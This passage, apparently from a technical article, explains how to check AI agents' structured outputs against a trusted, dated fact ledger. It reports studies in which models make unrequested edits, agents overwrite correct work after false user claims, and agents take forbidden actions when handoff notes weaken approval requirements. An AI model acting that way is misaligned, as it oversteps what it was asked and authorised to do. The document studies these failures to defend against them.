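Copying can also fail inside the arguments of a tool call. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had two models copy a sequence of identical items into a tool call. Both copied it exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make errors. The errors resembled those in the paper's main experiments, which tested how far models can count such items and where answers were often off by a round number such as 100. A sequence with 100 items missing is still text, so it passes a schema that requires only text.

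This result is only analogous to an agent getting a name or amount wrong. Dai and Fan used identical items because it is unusually easy to lose track of the current position when nothing in the sequence marks it. An order with several hundred identical lines would be similar, but such orders are rare.

### Changes between the model and the tool

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines cases where the model writes the correct argument but other software changes it. A tool call may pass through several programs before reaching the tool. Each program converts the call to text for the next one to parse, and a character that is ordinary in one program can have a special meaning in another.

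An agent might record a supplier's price by sending the text "$12,480", in double quotation marks, to a Unix command shell. The shell treats $1 as a variable. If that variable is empty, as it usually would be here, the shell passes on "2,480". The price is then 10,000 dollars too low, even though the model copied it correctly.

Intermediate programs can alter an agent's tool calls, directly changing names, amounts and settings. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* classifies such a change as silent if the result returned to the agent contains no error flag and no error message about parsing or quotation marks. Comparing the model's text with a fact ledger therefore isn't enough, because the text may be correct when the stored value is not. The paper proposes a program called INTACT, which rewrites each call into a form that the intermediate programs cannot alter and refuses calls that it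 cannot deliver as written.

### Unrequested improvements

A transposed digit looks like a copying error. Switching automatic renewal from off to on might be one too, but a model can also replace a value with one that seems more sensible. Researchers have measured this tendency most carefully in computer code, where they can determine the smallest repair that would have worked.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions that worked and introduced one or two small faults into each. Undoing the faults was therefore a known, minimal repair, and in half the cases it required changing a single token. The researchers asked models to fix the functions and measured how much more they changed than necessary. In the formula below, C is the faulty code, G the minimal repair, M the model's repair, and d the share of tokens that differ between two versions:

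excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

If a function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair changes one, a model that changes 21 has an excess of 0.20. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, repairs that passed the tests had an average excess of 0.195. In one example, the correct repair changed one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and handling of missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

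Extra changes are sometimes useful, so the researchers audited 100 of the most heavily edited repairs. Of the repairs they could classify, they judged 82.3% to contain unnecessary edits and the rest to be valid alternatives. Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting showing more than four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 when the prompt did not mention preservation.

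This evidence is at best an analogy, because a function can be written correctly in many ways, whereas order 1187 has only one correct amount. But Zhu and colleagues found that models often treated working code near a fault as suspect. The same tendency could lead an agent to "correct" the unusual spelling of a supplier's name or to switch on a renewal setting that seems to have been left off by mistake, though their experiment doesn't test this. An instruction to preserve everything else takes little effort to add and is probably worth including, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. The employee who asked for the new delivery address had already given that instruction.

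Users can also provoke unwanted changes by claiming that correct work is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents damaged correct work after such false claims, including agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 did more damage in three other harnesses than in Claude Code, mainly because it acted on the claim more often, not because it missed the evidence that the work was correct. The study isn't specifically about names or amounts, but a program that checks them could cause the same problem. If it wrongly reports a mismatch to the agent, the agent may replace a correct value.

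### Summaries for the next agent

Long jobs sometimes pass through several agents, each working from the previous agent's summary. Because a summary omits details, it can leave out conditions that still apply. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks in which some action was forbidden until a named authority approved it.

In each trial, a first model reviewed the full record and correctly identified the missing approval. The researchers then had a model write a handoff note in one of several ways, and another model chose an action based on the note without seeing the full policy. In one example, an agent had to send a summary about a vendor before a deadline, but the required security review had not happened. The handoff note described the approval as a formality that could follow later, and the next agent asked to send the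 summary.

The researchers counted a restriction as weakened if the note reduced it to a caveat, postponed it or left out essential details. The main comparison included 1,296 trials, and the table shows five of its conditions.

| How the restriction reached the next agent | Restriction weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised with its data fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
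| Placed within an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Keeping the note's structure helped a great deal, but more than a quarter of the restrictions still became weaker. A note can have every required field and still state a condition that is less strict than the original.

A correct final action also doesn't prove that the note was sound. The researchers tested each of 64 handoff notes, nearly all damaged, with two executing models. Without any repair, the models chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of cases. An instruction to check for authorisation reduced this to 1.6% but left the notes unrepaired, so another agent without that instruction could still choose the forbidden action. Restoring the full restriction to the notes reduced forbidden actions to zero.

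Several conditions deliberately made the restriction harder to preserve, for example by adding a deadline or repeated assurances that the risk was low. The researchers also simulated the multi-step summaries within a single model response instead of using a chain of separate agents. The percentages are therefore not estimates for ordinary office work.

The study is only an analogy for names and amounts, because an amount in a summary is either 12,480.00 euros or it isn't, while a requirement can weaken by degrees from "must" to "should". It applies more closely to settings, because a restriction often determines who may change a setting. If the company requires the finance department's approval before anyone switches on automatic renewal, the fact ledger can have a slot for that rule. The next agent can then get the rule directly from the ledger. This is similar to the condition in which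 Sun and colleagues passed restrictions on directly and none was weakened.

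## Building a ledger that can be trusted

An agent that takes a rule or an amount directly from the fact ledger avoids the errors in other agents' summaries, but not errors in the ledger. An entry can be miscopied or recorded without its conditions, and every later check will then use the faulty entry as the correct one.

### What an entry holds

The entry for the amount of order 1187 has to give the unit as well as the value, its source and its dates. A check that compared only the numbers would accept 12,480 dollars even if the correct unit was not dollars.

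Engram, an agent memory system described in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), stores similar fields and adds a pointer from each fact to the one it replaced. *SodaMem* (2026) also requires every lasting claim to be backed by a passage of source text, so anyone who doubts an entry can read the original wording.

The exact passage matters because a summary can sound more certain than the original. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that when memory systems condense conversations into stored facts, hedged remarks become confident statements and lose their sources, even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. An employee's "I think the pumps came to about 12,800" could become an entry of 12,800 euros.

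The ledger closes old entries instead of overwriting them, because checks of older documents still need the old values. Islam and colleagues compared their LEDGER memory system with Mem0, a memory product that overwrites a fact when it changes. Of 93 questions about earlier dates, LEDGER correctly answered 69 and Mem0 27. The two systems also extract and retrieve facts differently, so overwriting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

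Condensing the ledger can also lose information. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes an early design that saved space by merging facts that looked nearly the same. Merging them discarded details that later questions needed, and the design's score for recalling dialogue fell to 0.13. The published design only marks contradicted facts as superseded and does not merge any.

A program can test the ledger for contradictions before comparing any output with it. Two entries contradict each other, under the definition in *TOKI* (2026), if they give different values for the same property of the same thing and their periods share at least one moment. For entries with periods from s₁ to e₁ and from s₂ to e₂, each excluding its end, the periods overlap when

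max(s₁, s₂) < min(e₁, e₂)

The two delivery addresses of order 1187 pass this test. The Lindenweg entry ends and the Hafenweg entry starts on 14 September, so both sides of the inequality are the same date. If someone had added the new address without closing the old entry, the periods would overlap and the test would report a contradiction.

### The March price and the date of the news

Suppose Hartmann Pumpen charges 1,500.00 euros per pump until the end of March and 1,550.00 euros from 1 April. On 10 April, an agent prepares the payment for eight pumps delivered and invoiced in March. The correct amount is 12,000.00 euros. A check that used the current price would calculate 12,400.00 euros and wrongly flag the correct payment. It would also pass a 400-euro overpayment if the agent had used the April price by mistake.

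The check therefore has to look up facts as of the relevant date on the invoice, not the current date. The contract determines whether that is the order, delivery or invoice date. Health insurers face the same problem. *Temporal Versioning* describes a system that had to process each claim under the plan the patient had on the date of service, which could be a year in the past.

A single pair of dates is enough if the company learns of every change before it takes effect. To handle changes reported late, databases separate *valid time*, the period in which a value was true in the world, from *recording time*, the period in which the database contained it. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the program that stores a fact supplies its valid time, and the database sets the recording time.

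Dataversity, a data-management publication, illustrates the difference with an example from the software author Martin Fowler. A payroll system lists an employee's rate as $100 a day from 1 January, and the company runs the payroll on 25 February. On 15 March, it learns that the rate rose to $211 on 15 February. In Dataversity's extension of the example, the company later learns that the new rate was actually $250.

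*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives every entry four timestamps, two for each kind of time. The payroll example then has the following entries, assuming the company recorded the original rate on 1 January and the final correction on 1 April.

| Daily rate | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 January | none | 1 January | 15 March |
| $100 | 1 January | 15 February | 15 March | none |
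| $211 | 15 February | none | 15 March | 1 April |
| $250 | 15 February | none | 1 April | none |

A query now needs two times: the as-of time t and a time k that limits it to what the ledger contained at that moment. If an entry is valid from s to e, recorded at r and superseded at w, it answers the query when

s ≤ t < e and r ≤ k < w

The rate for 25 February (t) is $100 as known on that same day (k), $211 as known on 20 March and $250 as known on 5 April. In *Temporal Patterns*, Fowler (2005) makes the same distinction between what a customer's address was on a certain date and what the company thought it was when it sent the bill.

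An ordinary check sets k to the present. Setting k to the date of an earlier check shows whether the agent made a mistake or the company received the information late. An agent that paid $100 a day on 25 February correctly followed the records available then, although the company still owes the employee money. The insurance system had to preserve old values for a similar reason. If it denied a claim for birth control pills because the patient was wrongly recorded as male, the insurer had to correct the record retroactively and still be able to explain the denial.

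### Write rules and trusted sources

Dates don't determine which of two conflicting sources is right. Many memory systems leave that decision to a language model. In LEDGER, a language model reads each session and proposes claims, such as "the payments service runs on PostgreSQL 14", but ordinary code decides what happens to them.

The code ranks sources by kind. User messages, tool results and code changes have trust level 3, documents have level 2, and the assistant's own messages and tool calls have level 1. Islam and colleagues assume that users know their own systems and that logs and code changes show those systems directly. Documents are often right but can be out of date, and an assistant's messages are guesses or intentions. The code applies one of five rules to each claim:

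| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce | The slot has no current value and the source has level 2 or 3 | Opens an entry |
| Hold | The slot has no current value and the source has level 1 | Keeps the value aside as unconfirmed |
| Restate | The value is the same as the current one | Adds the source to the entry and keeps the higher trust level |
| Supersede | The value differs and the source is at least as trusted as the current entry | Closes the current entry and opens a new one |
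| Dispute | The value differs and the source is less trusted | Keeps the value for audit only |

The full history of the payments service's database uses four of these rules and ends with a deletion:

| Day | Source | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce |
| 3 | README file | PostgreSQL 12 | Dispute |
| 5 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate |
| 9 | Migration log | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede |
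| 12 | User | "forget the database" | Erase all values and keep a marker of the deletion |

A memory that always accepted the newest statement would have switched to PostgreSQL 12 on day 3. LEDGER keeps version 14 because the README has a lower trust level than the user. The migration log has the same trust level as the user, so its newer value replaces version 14 on day 9.

The language model can still misread a source, so before applying any rule, the code checks that the proposed value occurs in the text the model cites. This would catch the error if a model read 12,480 in the signed order and proposed 12,840. It wouldn't catch the error if the model cited an employee's sentence "the amount is not 12,840", because the wrong figure occurs there. If the source is already a database, a company can avoid misreadings by copying the values with ordinary code.

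LEDGER's ranking would need changes before it could protect a purchase order. It ranks all user messages highest, so an employee's casual remark that order 1187 came to 12,840 euros would replace the amount from the signed order. A company would probably want to rank sources separately for each slot. The signed order could outrank an employee on the amount, while an authorised employee's request could change the delivery address.

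### What the LEDGER tests measured

Islam and colleagues tested LEDGER as a memory that supplies facts to a language model, not as a checker of an agent's output. In their main test, simulated users discussed software projects over many sessions while facts changed and sources disagreed. A model then answered questions using what each memory system supplied. The strongest alternative was full replay, which sent the entire history with every question.

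The researchers tested their system on five sets of synthetic histories that they had not used during development. The ledger alone answered 88.2% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for full replay. Searching the raw conversation when the ledger had no answer raised the system's score to 91.1%.

The second test used 210 questions from LongMemEval, a public benchmark of long chat histories. A version that always added raw conversation to the ledger's facts scored 74.8%, the same as full replay, while using about 1% of the text. The ledger alone scored 41.0%, largely because many of the questions are about a single detail mentioned in an otherwise unrelated chat. With so few questions, the equal scores don't establish that the combined version is as good as full replay.

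For a checker, the facts the ledger supplies matter more than the model's final answers. In the synthetic histories used for development, LEDGER supplied an outdated or less trusted value for 4 of 512 questions, while full replay did so for 249. Most of the ledger's 47 failures were missing values. In 20 cases it didn't connect the question to the right slot, and in 16 the question was about a date before the first value the ledger had captured. A missing value is usually less harmful than a wrong one, because the checker can abstain.

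The test's design partly explains these favourable results. The researchers wrote the histories, the answer key and the system, and all three follow the same ranking of sources. Conflicting claims came only from documents and the assistant, never from a mistaken user. The test shows that LEDGER follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is right. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) takes its changes from real bug fixes on GitHub, but like the LEDGER test, it tests a memory rather than a checker.

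LEDGER's guarantees depend on four assumptions:

1. The language model extracts every stated value correctly and always assigns it to the same slot.
2. The system connects each question or deletion request to the right slots.
3. The ranking of sources reflects how reliable they are.
4. A value starts to hold when someone states it.

The last assumption is a serious problem for checking invoices. If Hartmann Pumpen announced on 20 April that a new price had applied since 1 April, LEDGER would date the change to 20 April and use the old price to check a delivery made on 10 April. The synthetic histories never tested this, because every change in them was reported on the day it happened. *SodaMem* instead closes the old value on the date the new one takes effect, as invoice checks require.

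If the third assumption fails, the ledger can keep a wrong value. For example, if a user gives the wrong database version and a newer document gives the right one, LEDGER treats the document as a dispute. The correct value stays in the audit records, where a person can find it, but the ledger keeps supplying the wrong one.

### Old versions, stale evidence and lapsed approvals

If the agent also consults the ledger, it has to recognise which entries are out of date. *TEM* (Song, Zhuang and Shi, 2026) tested how best to present old values to a language model. Its system groups all values of the same property of the same subject, orders them by the session in which they arrived and labels every value except the latest "historical". It assigns the labels before it searches the store, so an old value keeps its label even when the search misses the newest value.

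The researchers asked four open models 420 questions about invented people who changed homes, jobs and favourite drinks. Sixty of the questions were about where someone had lived just before their latest move. The table gives the range across the four models.

| What the memory kept | Correct, all questions | Correct, previous home |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value only | 29.8–43.3% | 0–8.3% |
| All values in order, unlabelled | 19.8–74.5% | 41.7–81.7% |
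| All values in order, labelled | 75.7–97.6% | 96.7–100% |

Keeping the history without labels made one model, Llama 3.1-8B, less accurate overall than keeping only the latest value. A model that reads the entries apparently needs the labels, though a program that selects entries by date doesn't. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name. The labels made little difference on a public set of 1,540 questions about longer conversations, where answers often depended on details of events.

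TEM also orders values by when they arrived, so it has the same problem as LEDGER with information that arrives late. If one session contains two conflicting values, TEM treats both as current.

A ledger can miss a change if nobody reports it. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026), a memory for coding agents, therefore checks whether the source of a claim has changed. It attaches to each claim a hash, a short code computed from the exact content that supported the claim. If the content changes, so does its hash, and the system marks the claim as stale.

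EA-Graph records the strength of the evidence separately, as unknown, partial or proven. The system does not use stale claims, even proven ones. A conclusion that rests on several claims gets the grade of the weakest one.

In the paper's example, two prices depend on different entries in the same table of rates, 0.10 for ordinary customers and 0.80 for VIPs. An update leaves the ordinary rate unchanged but omits the VIP rate. EA-Graph keeps the claim about the ordinary price and marks the claim about the VIP price as unprovable, because there is no new value to compare. It also leaves the old VIP rate in the software, since a missing value doesn't prove that the old one is wrong.

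The more content a hash covers, the more claims are flagged unnecessarily. In the generated test projects, treating every claim about a changed file as suspect flagged about 88 of 96 program behaviours, although only about 17 were affected. For order 1187, the hash for the amount should cover only the price clause of the signed order, so that correcting a telephone number elsewhere in the document doesn't make the amount stale.

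The researchers then gave Claude agents updated projects and asked which earlier claims still held. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, taking off points for both missed claims and false alarms. The smaller model, Haiku 4.5, had a median score of 1.00 with EA-Graph and 0.27 with ordinary written notes. The larger Sonnet 5 scored nearly as well with notes as with EA-Graph. The tests covered only claims graded as proven, so they provide no evidence about the separate grades.

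Some entries depend on other entries instead of directly on a document. Suppose the finance department approves order 1187 at 12,480.00 euros. If the amount later changes, the approval should lapse, even though nobody has withdrawn it and the original document is unchanged.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether, a memory built for this kind of dependency. In one of the paper's simulated histories, an agent verifies a software library that depends on a signing key. Many sessions later, a notice announces that the key has been revoked, without mentioning the library. A memory that stores facts separately still contains the true but outdated statement that the library passed verification.

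Tether records what each result depends on when the agent obtains it. Before supplying a result that passed its own check, Tether follows the recorded dependencies through the whole store. If anything the result depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, Tether supplies "not established" instead of "passed". It doesn't change the result to "failed", because only a new check can determine that.

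With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that depended, directly or indirectly, on something that had failed. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. But these figures come from histories that stated the dependencies together with the results. When the dependencies were stated in a separate session, Tether's rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%, mainly because the language model failed to record some of them. A purchasing system could use its own code to link each approval to the amount it covers, so the link wouldn't depend on a model recording it.

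### Keeping the agent's statements out of the ledger

The ledger's entry for the new delivery address has to come from the employee's original request, which gives Hafenweg 18, and not from the agent's output. If the agent wrote Hafenweg 81 and that address were copied into the ledger, the two would match and the check would miss the error.

The same circularity can arise over a longer conversation. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's output by testing whether each statement rests on earlier claims that still stand. If someone withdraws a claim, the system can identify every recorded conclusion that depended on it. But the system uses the conversation as its record, so if an agent gives a wrong amount early on and nobody challenges it, that amount can support the same error later.

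Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied what happens when an agent keeps reading its own conclusions. The agent retrieved some records from a store, answered a question and added its answer as a new record, and no records were ever removed. The researchers planted false records at the start and tracked whether they spread or became diluted. In most runs, the false records ended up either rare or almost everywhere.

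In a test with real facts, when every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood in 41% to 71% of cases, depending on how well they already knew the fact. Using larger models did not solve the problem, and false records came to dominate in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers inserted the false records themselves, so the experiments don't show how often such records appear in real systems.

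One safeguard is to ask the model several times whether a new fact is correct and store it only if the answers agree. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) reports that such a test reduced the number of invented facts in memory on three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found the opposite. In their store, a consistency test favored the false records, which were in the majority, and raised their share to about 99%. The results may differ because of what the model consults. Asking repeatedly can reveal a mistake if the model checks an independent source, but if it checks the store itself, it can agree with the same error every time.

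Labelling records by source did not help in these experiments unless the label indicated which records were true. A ledger therefore needs rules based on the source, such as LEDGER's hold rule. If the assistant is the first to state a value, LEDGER holds it back until a trusted source states the same value, and the entry starts from the trusted statement. In a small test on the synthetic histories, this rule reduced wrong answers from six to four without losing any correct ones.

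EA-Graph likewise accepts a model's output as proven only with a deterministic check or a verified observation. Tether's instructions let the model withdraw a passing result but not create one by reasoning. An agent can thus report that an entry looks wrong without being able to replace it.

A wrong value could still get around these rules indirectly. Suppose the agent saves 12,840.00 euros in the purchasing database and a tool then reads the amount back. LEDGER would reject the figure in the agent's own message, but it gives tool results the highest trust, so the same figure would supersede the amount from the signed order. To prevent this, the company could take entries only from records that the agent cannot change, or have the database log which account made each change and exclude changes made by the agent's account.

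## Matching fields to ledger entries and comparing them

Once the ledger contains only entries that the agent could not have written, a program can compare them with the agent's output. For order 1187, it must match the field "amount_eur" to the right slot, find the entry that applied on 14 September, and decide whether 12840.00 and "12,480.00 euros" are the same value. A poorly chosen rule for that last step can accept a wrong amount or reject a correct one.

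### The procedure

The program begins by flattening the output, which means breaking nested objects and lists into pairs of a path and a value. In order 1187, "amount_eur" is the path of the amount. If the order also had a list of lines, "lines.0.quantity" would be the path of the quantity on the first line, since programmers usually count from zero. A value at the end of a path is a leaf. The program then works through the leaves:

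```text
order = order number in the employee's request

for each (path, value) in flatten(output):
    slot  = slot_for(order, path)
    entry = ledger entry for slot at the as-of time
    if there is no entry, or conversion of either value fails:
        verdict = abstain
    else if canonical(value) equals canonical(entry.value):
        verdict = match
    else:
        verdict = mismatch
    record path, both original values, entry.source, verdict

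for each slot of the order that no path reached:
    record "missing from the output"
```

The function slot_for is a lookup table that a developer writes once for each kind of object. It needs a stable identifier, here the order number, which must come from the request. If the program took it from the output, an agent that returned all of order 1178 by mistake would pass, because every value would match the ledger's entries for that order. The output's "order_id" is just another leaf to compare with the request.

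Conversion fails when a value is ambiguous, such as "about 12,500" in a text field for an amount. The program should then abstain, because any number it picked would be a guess. The last loop detects missing fields, which the program would miss if it checked only the fields it received.

### Exact-value accuracy

Singh and colleagues use the same flattening to score models in their benchmark. Let G be the reference answer, as a set of paths with their values, and P the model's output in the same form. Their main measure is

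value accuracy = (number of paths p in G for which G[p] = P[p]) / (number of paths in G)

The agent's version of order 1187 matches the reference on two of five leaves (40%), the order number and the new address.

The formula counts a missing leaf as an error but ignores an extra one, because it covers only the paths in the reference. If the agent added an extra line for 300 euros to an otherwise perfect order, the accuracy would still be 100%. Singh and colleagues therefore report a separate measure of structure, which falls when the output contains paths that are not in the reference. In the procedure above, the extra line would lead to abstentions, since the ledger has no entries for it.

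A percentage score is useful for ranking models but not for deciding whether to save an order. An object with 99 correct values and one wrong bank account scores 99%, so that decision should be based on the verdicts for individual fields rather than their average.

### Lists in a different order

Suppose order 1187 includes its two lines, and the agent returns them unchanged but in reverse order:

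| Position | Ledger | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | L1, pump, 8 at 1,500.00 euros | L2, delivery, 1 at 480.00 euros |
| 1 | L2, delivery, 1 at 480.00 euros | L1, pump, 8 at 1,500.00 euros |

Each line has four leaves: an identifier, an item, a quantity and a unit price. If the program matches leaves by position, it reports all eight as mismatches, even though the order has no errors. If the developer uses the line identifier in the path instead, so that "lines.L1.quantity" replaces "lines.0.quantity", all eight agree.

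Missing lines cause the same problem. If an agent drops the first of twenty lines, every later line moves up one place, and the program compares each with the wrong entry. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which presents a dataset of experiments on a coating process called cold spray, reports this problem with scientific articles, because a person and a model may list the same experiments in different orders.

The order of items in a list is sometimes part of the answer. Singh and colleagues score by position because order matters for speaker turns, timelines and the lines of a receipt, although a purchasing department might not care about the order of receipt lines. *Object Aligner* (2026), a tool for scoring JSON output, lets the developer state in the schema whether order counts for each list. It also handles short lists in which each position has its own meaning, such as a latitude followed by a longitude.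 A ledger check needs the same information about each list, since the lines of an order can come in any sequence but the sequence of approvers may matter.

Benchmark records often lack identifiers, so they are paired by their contents. *ExtractBench*, the test with the Texas water form, uses the one-to-one pairing that leaves the fewest mismatched cells. *An adaptable JSON Diff Framework* (2023) likewise treats approximate matching as a search for the set of pairs that differ least. This is a fair way to score extraction, but the pairing depends on the values under test, so an error can change which records the program compares. A ledger check should use stable identifiers where they exist.

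### Canonical forms

The program converts both values to a canonical form, one standard way of writing them, and tests whether they are equal. For text, *PUMA* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with Polish text and images, deletes everything except letters and digits and makes all letters lower case. "Hartmann Pumpen GmbH" then equals "HARTMANN-PUMPEN GMBH", which is probably what a company would want.

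The same rule would be dangerous for much of what a ledger stores. It turns "Lindenweg 4-6" and "Lindenweg 46" into the same address. If a system stores amounts as text, a refund of "-480.00" and a charge of "48,000" both become "48000". Each type of value therefore needs its own form:

| Type | Canonical form | If too loose, passes | If too strict, rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | currency, sign and a whole number of cents | 12,840.00 for 12,480.00, with a 3% tolerance | 12480 for 12,480.00, when compared as text |
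| Calculated amount | the same, after a stated rounding rule | 249.99 for 249.61, when rounded to whole euros | 249.60 for 249.61, when the two systems round half a cent differently |
| Name | standard Unicode characters and single spaces | Hartman for Hartmann, with one wrong letter allowed | the correct name with two spaces in it |
| Setting | one value from a fixed list, after filling in defaults | a missing value for "off", although the software's default is "on" | a missing value for "off", although the default is also "off" |

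### Amounts

Most programming languages store fractions in binary unless the developer chooses otherwise, and binary cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 typically gives 0.30000000000000004, which fails an exact comparison with 0.3. Developers often allow a tolerance for this reason. A tolerance of a tenth of a cent is harmless, but a percentage tolerance can let wrong amounts pass. One percent of 12,480 euros is 124.80 euros, so a 1% tolerance would accept 12,408.00, which has two digits swapped.

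Decimal arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. The program reads 12480.00 as 1,248,000 cents and compares whole numbers. It has to read the amount from the original text, because many JSON parsers convert numbers to binary floating point. The number of decimal places depends on the currency, since the yen uses none in practice and the Kuwaiti dinar uses three.

Calculated amounts need an explicit rounding rule, while amounts the agent only had to copy need no rounding. For example, a 2% discount on 12,480.25 euros is 249.605 euros. Rounding half a cent up gives 249.61, while rounding it to the nearest even digit, as is common in banking, gives 249.60. Both methods are valid, so the program should use the rule in the contract.

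Each source also needs a rule for reading its numbers. An amount written as "12,480" on an English invoice may appear as "12.480" on a German one. A program that guesses the format could read the German figure as 12 euros and 48 cents.

The currency is part of the value, so an amount in dollars is a mismatch even if it is worth the ledger's 12,480 euros that day. To compare signs, the developer has to know how each system records refunds. Some use a negative number, some put the number in brackets, and others store a positive number with the label "refund". Ignoring the sign would let a refund pass as a charge, and comparing the raw text would reject a matching refund because of its brackets.

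### Names

Two names can look identical on screen but be stored differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows "ü" as a single character or as a "u" followed by a separate mark for the dots. A direct comparison of the two versions would report a false mismatch for a supplier called Müller. Unicode's NFC conversion turns both versions into the single character. The program should also replace repeated and non-breaking spaces with ordinary single spaces.

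Stronger conversions can remove real differences. NFKC, a looser Unicode conversion, replaces "²" with "2", which is harmless in "m²" but turns 10² into 102. Removing accents makes Müller and Muller the same, although they can be different companies. Ignoring capital letters is usually safe for company names but not for case-sensitive identifiers.

Approximate matching goes further and would hide the error in order 1187. "Hartman Pumpen GmbH" differs by one letter from the correct 20-character name, so a program that required 95% similarity would accept it. If the supplier really uses a second spelling, the company can add it to the ledger as an alias, so that the program accepts that spelling without accepting other misspellings.

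*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate matching in a benchmark that simulates phone calls to an electricity company's billing line, where an AI agent must verify callers before opening their accounts. The verification tool compares names with Soundex, a method that keeps a name's first letter and converts the consonants after it into digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. Hartman and Hartmann both become H635, so the tool doesn't catch an agent entering one in place of the other. But it can reject "Kamila" for "Camila", even though they sound the same, because the first letters differ.

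Of 4,200 calls, 1,027 passed verification only because of the sound-alike match, and 336 of the calls that met all the benchmark's requirements, roughly three in ten, depended on it. This leniency is reasonable on the telephone because speech recognition can misspell a name that the caller pronounced correctly, and the caller also has to give an account number and another detail. The supplier's name in order 1187 arrives as text, so the same reasoning doesn't apply.

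### Settings and missing values

A setting has few possible values, so approximate matching makes no sense. The program must still decide which values count as the same, because a ledger may store "off" where the output has false. It should translate from a short list of permitted spellings and abstain on anything else. General-purpose conversions are risky. In Python, for example, converting the text "false" to a truth value gives true, because any text that isn't empty counts as true.

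Many programs treat zero, empty text, false and null as equivalent in simple tests, even though they can mean different things. A credit limit of 0 may mean that a customer gets no credit, while null may mean that there is no limit.

When a field is missing from the output, some receiving software keeps the stored value, while other software replaces the whole record and fills in a default. If the schema for order 1187 made the renewal field optional and the purchasing software's default were "on", an agent could switch renewal on by leaving the field out. The program should work out what the software will save and compare that with the ledger. This also avoids false alarms over omitted defaults, such as the missing sizes that count as errors in OrderBench, the restaurant test.

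### Order 1187 in the procedure

For order 1187, the as-of time is 14 September, after the company recorded the employee's request. If it were one day earlier, the program would fetch the Lindenweg address and reject the requested change.

| Path | Trusted value | Agent's value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_id | 1187 (from the request) | 1187 | match |
| supplier | Hartmann Pumpen GmbH | Hartman Pumpen GmbH | mismatch |
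| delivery_address | Hafenweg 18, 34125 Kassel | Hafenweg 18, 34125 Kassel | match |
| amount_eur | EUR, 1,248,000 cents | EUR, 1,284,000 cents | mismatch |
| auto_renewal | off | on | mismatch |

The program finds all three silent changes. If it used Soundex for the name and a 3% tolerance for the amount, it would find only the change to the renewal setting. If it compared everything as raw text, it would still find all three, but it would also reject a correct order, because "12,480.00 euros" doesn't match 12480.00 as text, and "off" doesn't match false.

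### Code or a language model as the comparer

A language model could do the comparison without any of these rules. It would probably treat "off" and false as equivalent, so a developer wouldn't have to anticipate every notation. But it might miss a transposed digit, as the model judges in DELEGATE-52 often missed serious errors.

Meyer and colleagues compared ordinary code with language models by having each carry out the same 744 checks on the same evidence from 97 completed calls. Some checks concerned records of the agent's tool calls, such as whether it had made exactly the required account changes. Others concerned what the agent said, such as whether it had stated the right figure. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the code on 99.1% of checks and GPT-5.6 Luna on 98.9%.

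That left 15 disagreements across the two models. On review, the model was right in 7 and the code in 8. All the code's errors came from parsing speech, such as misreading spoken postal codes or confusing the number of instalments with the length of a payment plan. The models' errors included overlooking a clause, missing that an agent had switched a setting off and on again, and giving a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had just quoted.

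Where the errors occurred is more informative than the near-tie. Ten of the disagreements were about speech and five were about records of tool calls. The code's seven errors all involved speech, so it was right in all five disagreements about tool records, while the models were right in seven of the ten about speech. The numbers are tiny, but they fit with using code and models for different tasks. Code can compare values that are already in fields, as in order 1187, and a model may be better at finding a value in a conversation.

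The agreement rates don't measure accuracy, because neither method was a verified answer key. The code and the model could both have been wrong where they agreed. All the researchers work for Veris AI, which built the simulation platform.

Precise instructions seem to help a model judge. An earlier version, working from general written criteria, agreed with the code on 76 of 88 calls. Agreement rose to 85 when the judge had explicit checks and the same evidence as the code, although the researchers made both changes at once. A later audit of the main experiment still found 13 calls that the model had wrongly failed because it mishandled a numerical tolerance. Code can apply a tolerance the same way every time, so it makes sense to have the model extract the figure and leave the arithmetic to code.

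### Correct content in the wrong format

A comparer that is strict about format can reject correct content. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, adapted more than 80 benchmarks to a common system for testing agents and examined why agents failed. Two panels of three people independently labelled 182 failed runs. One label was for answers that were at least partly correct but that the benchmark's checker rejected because of their format, such as 4.0 where the checker expected 4, or a field name in a different style.

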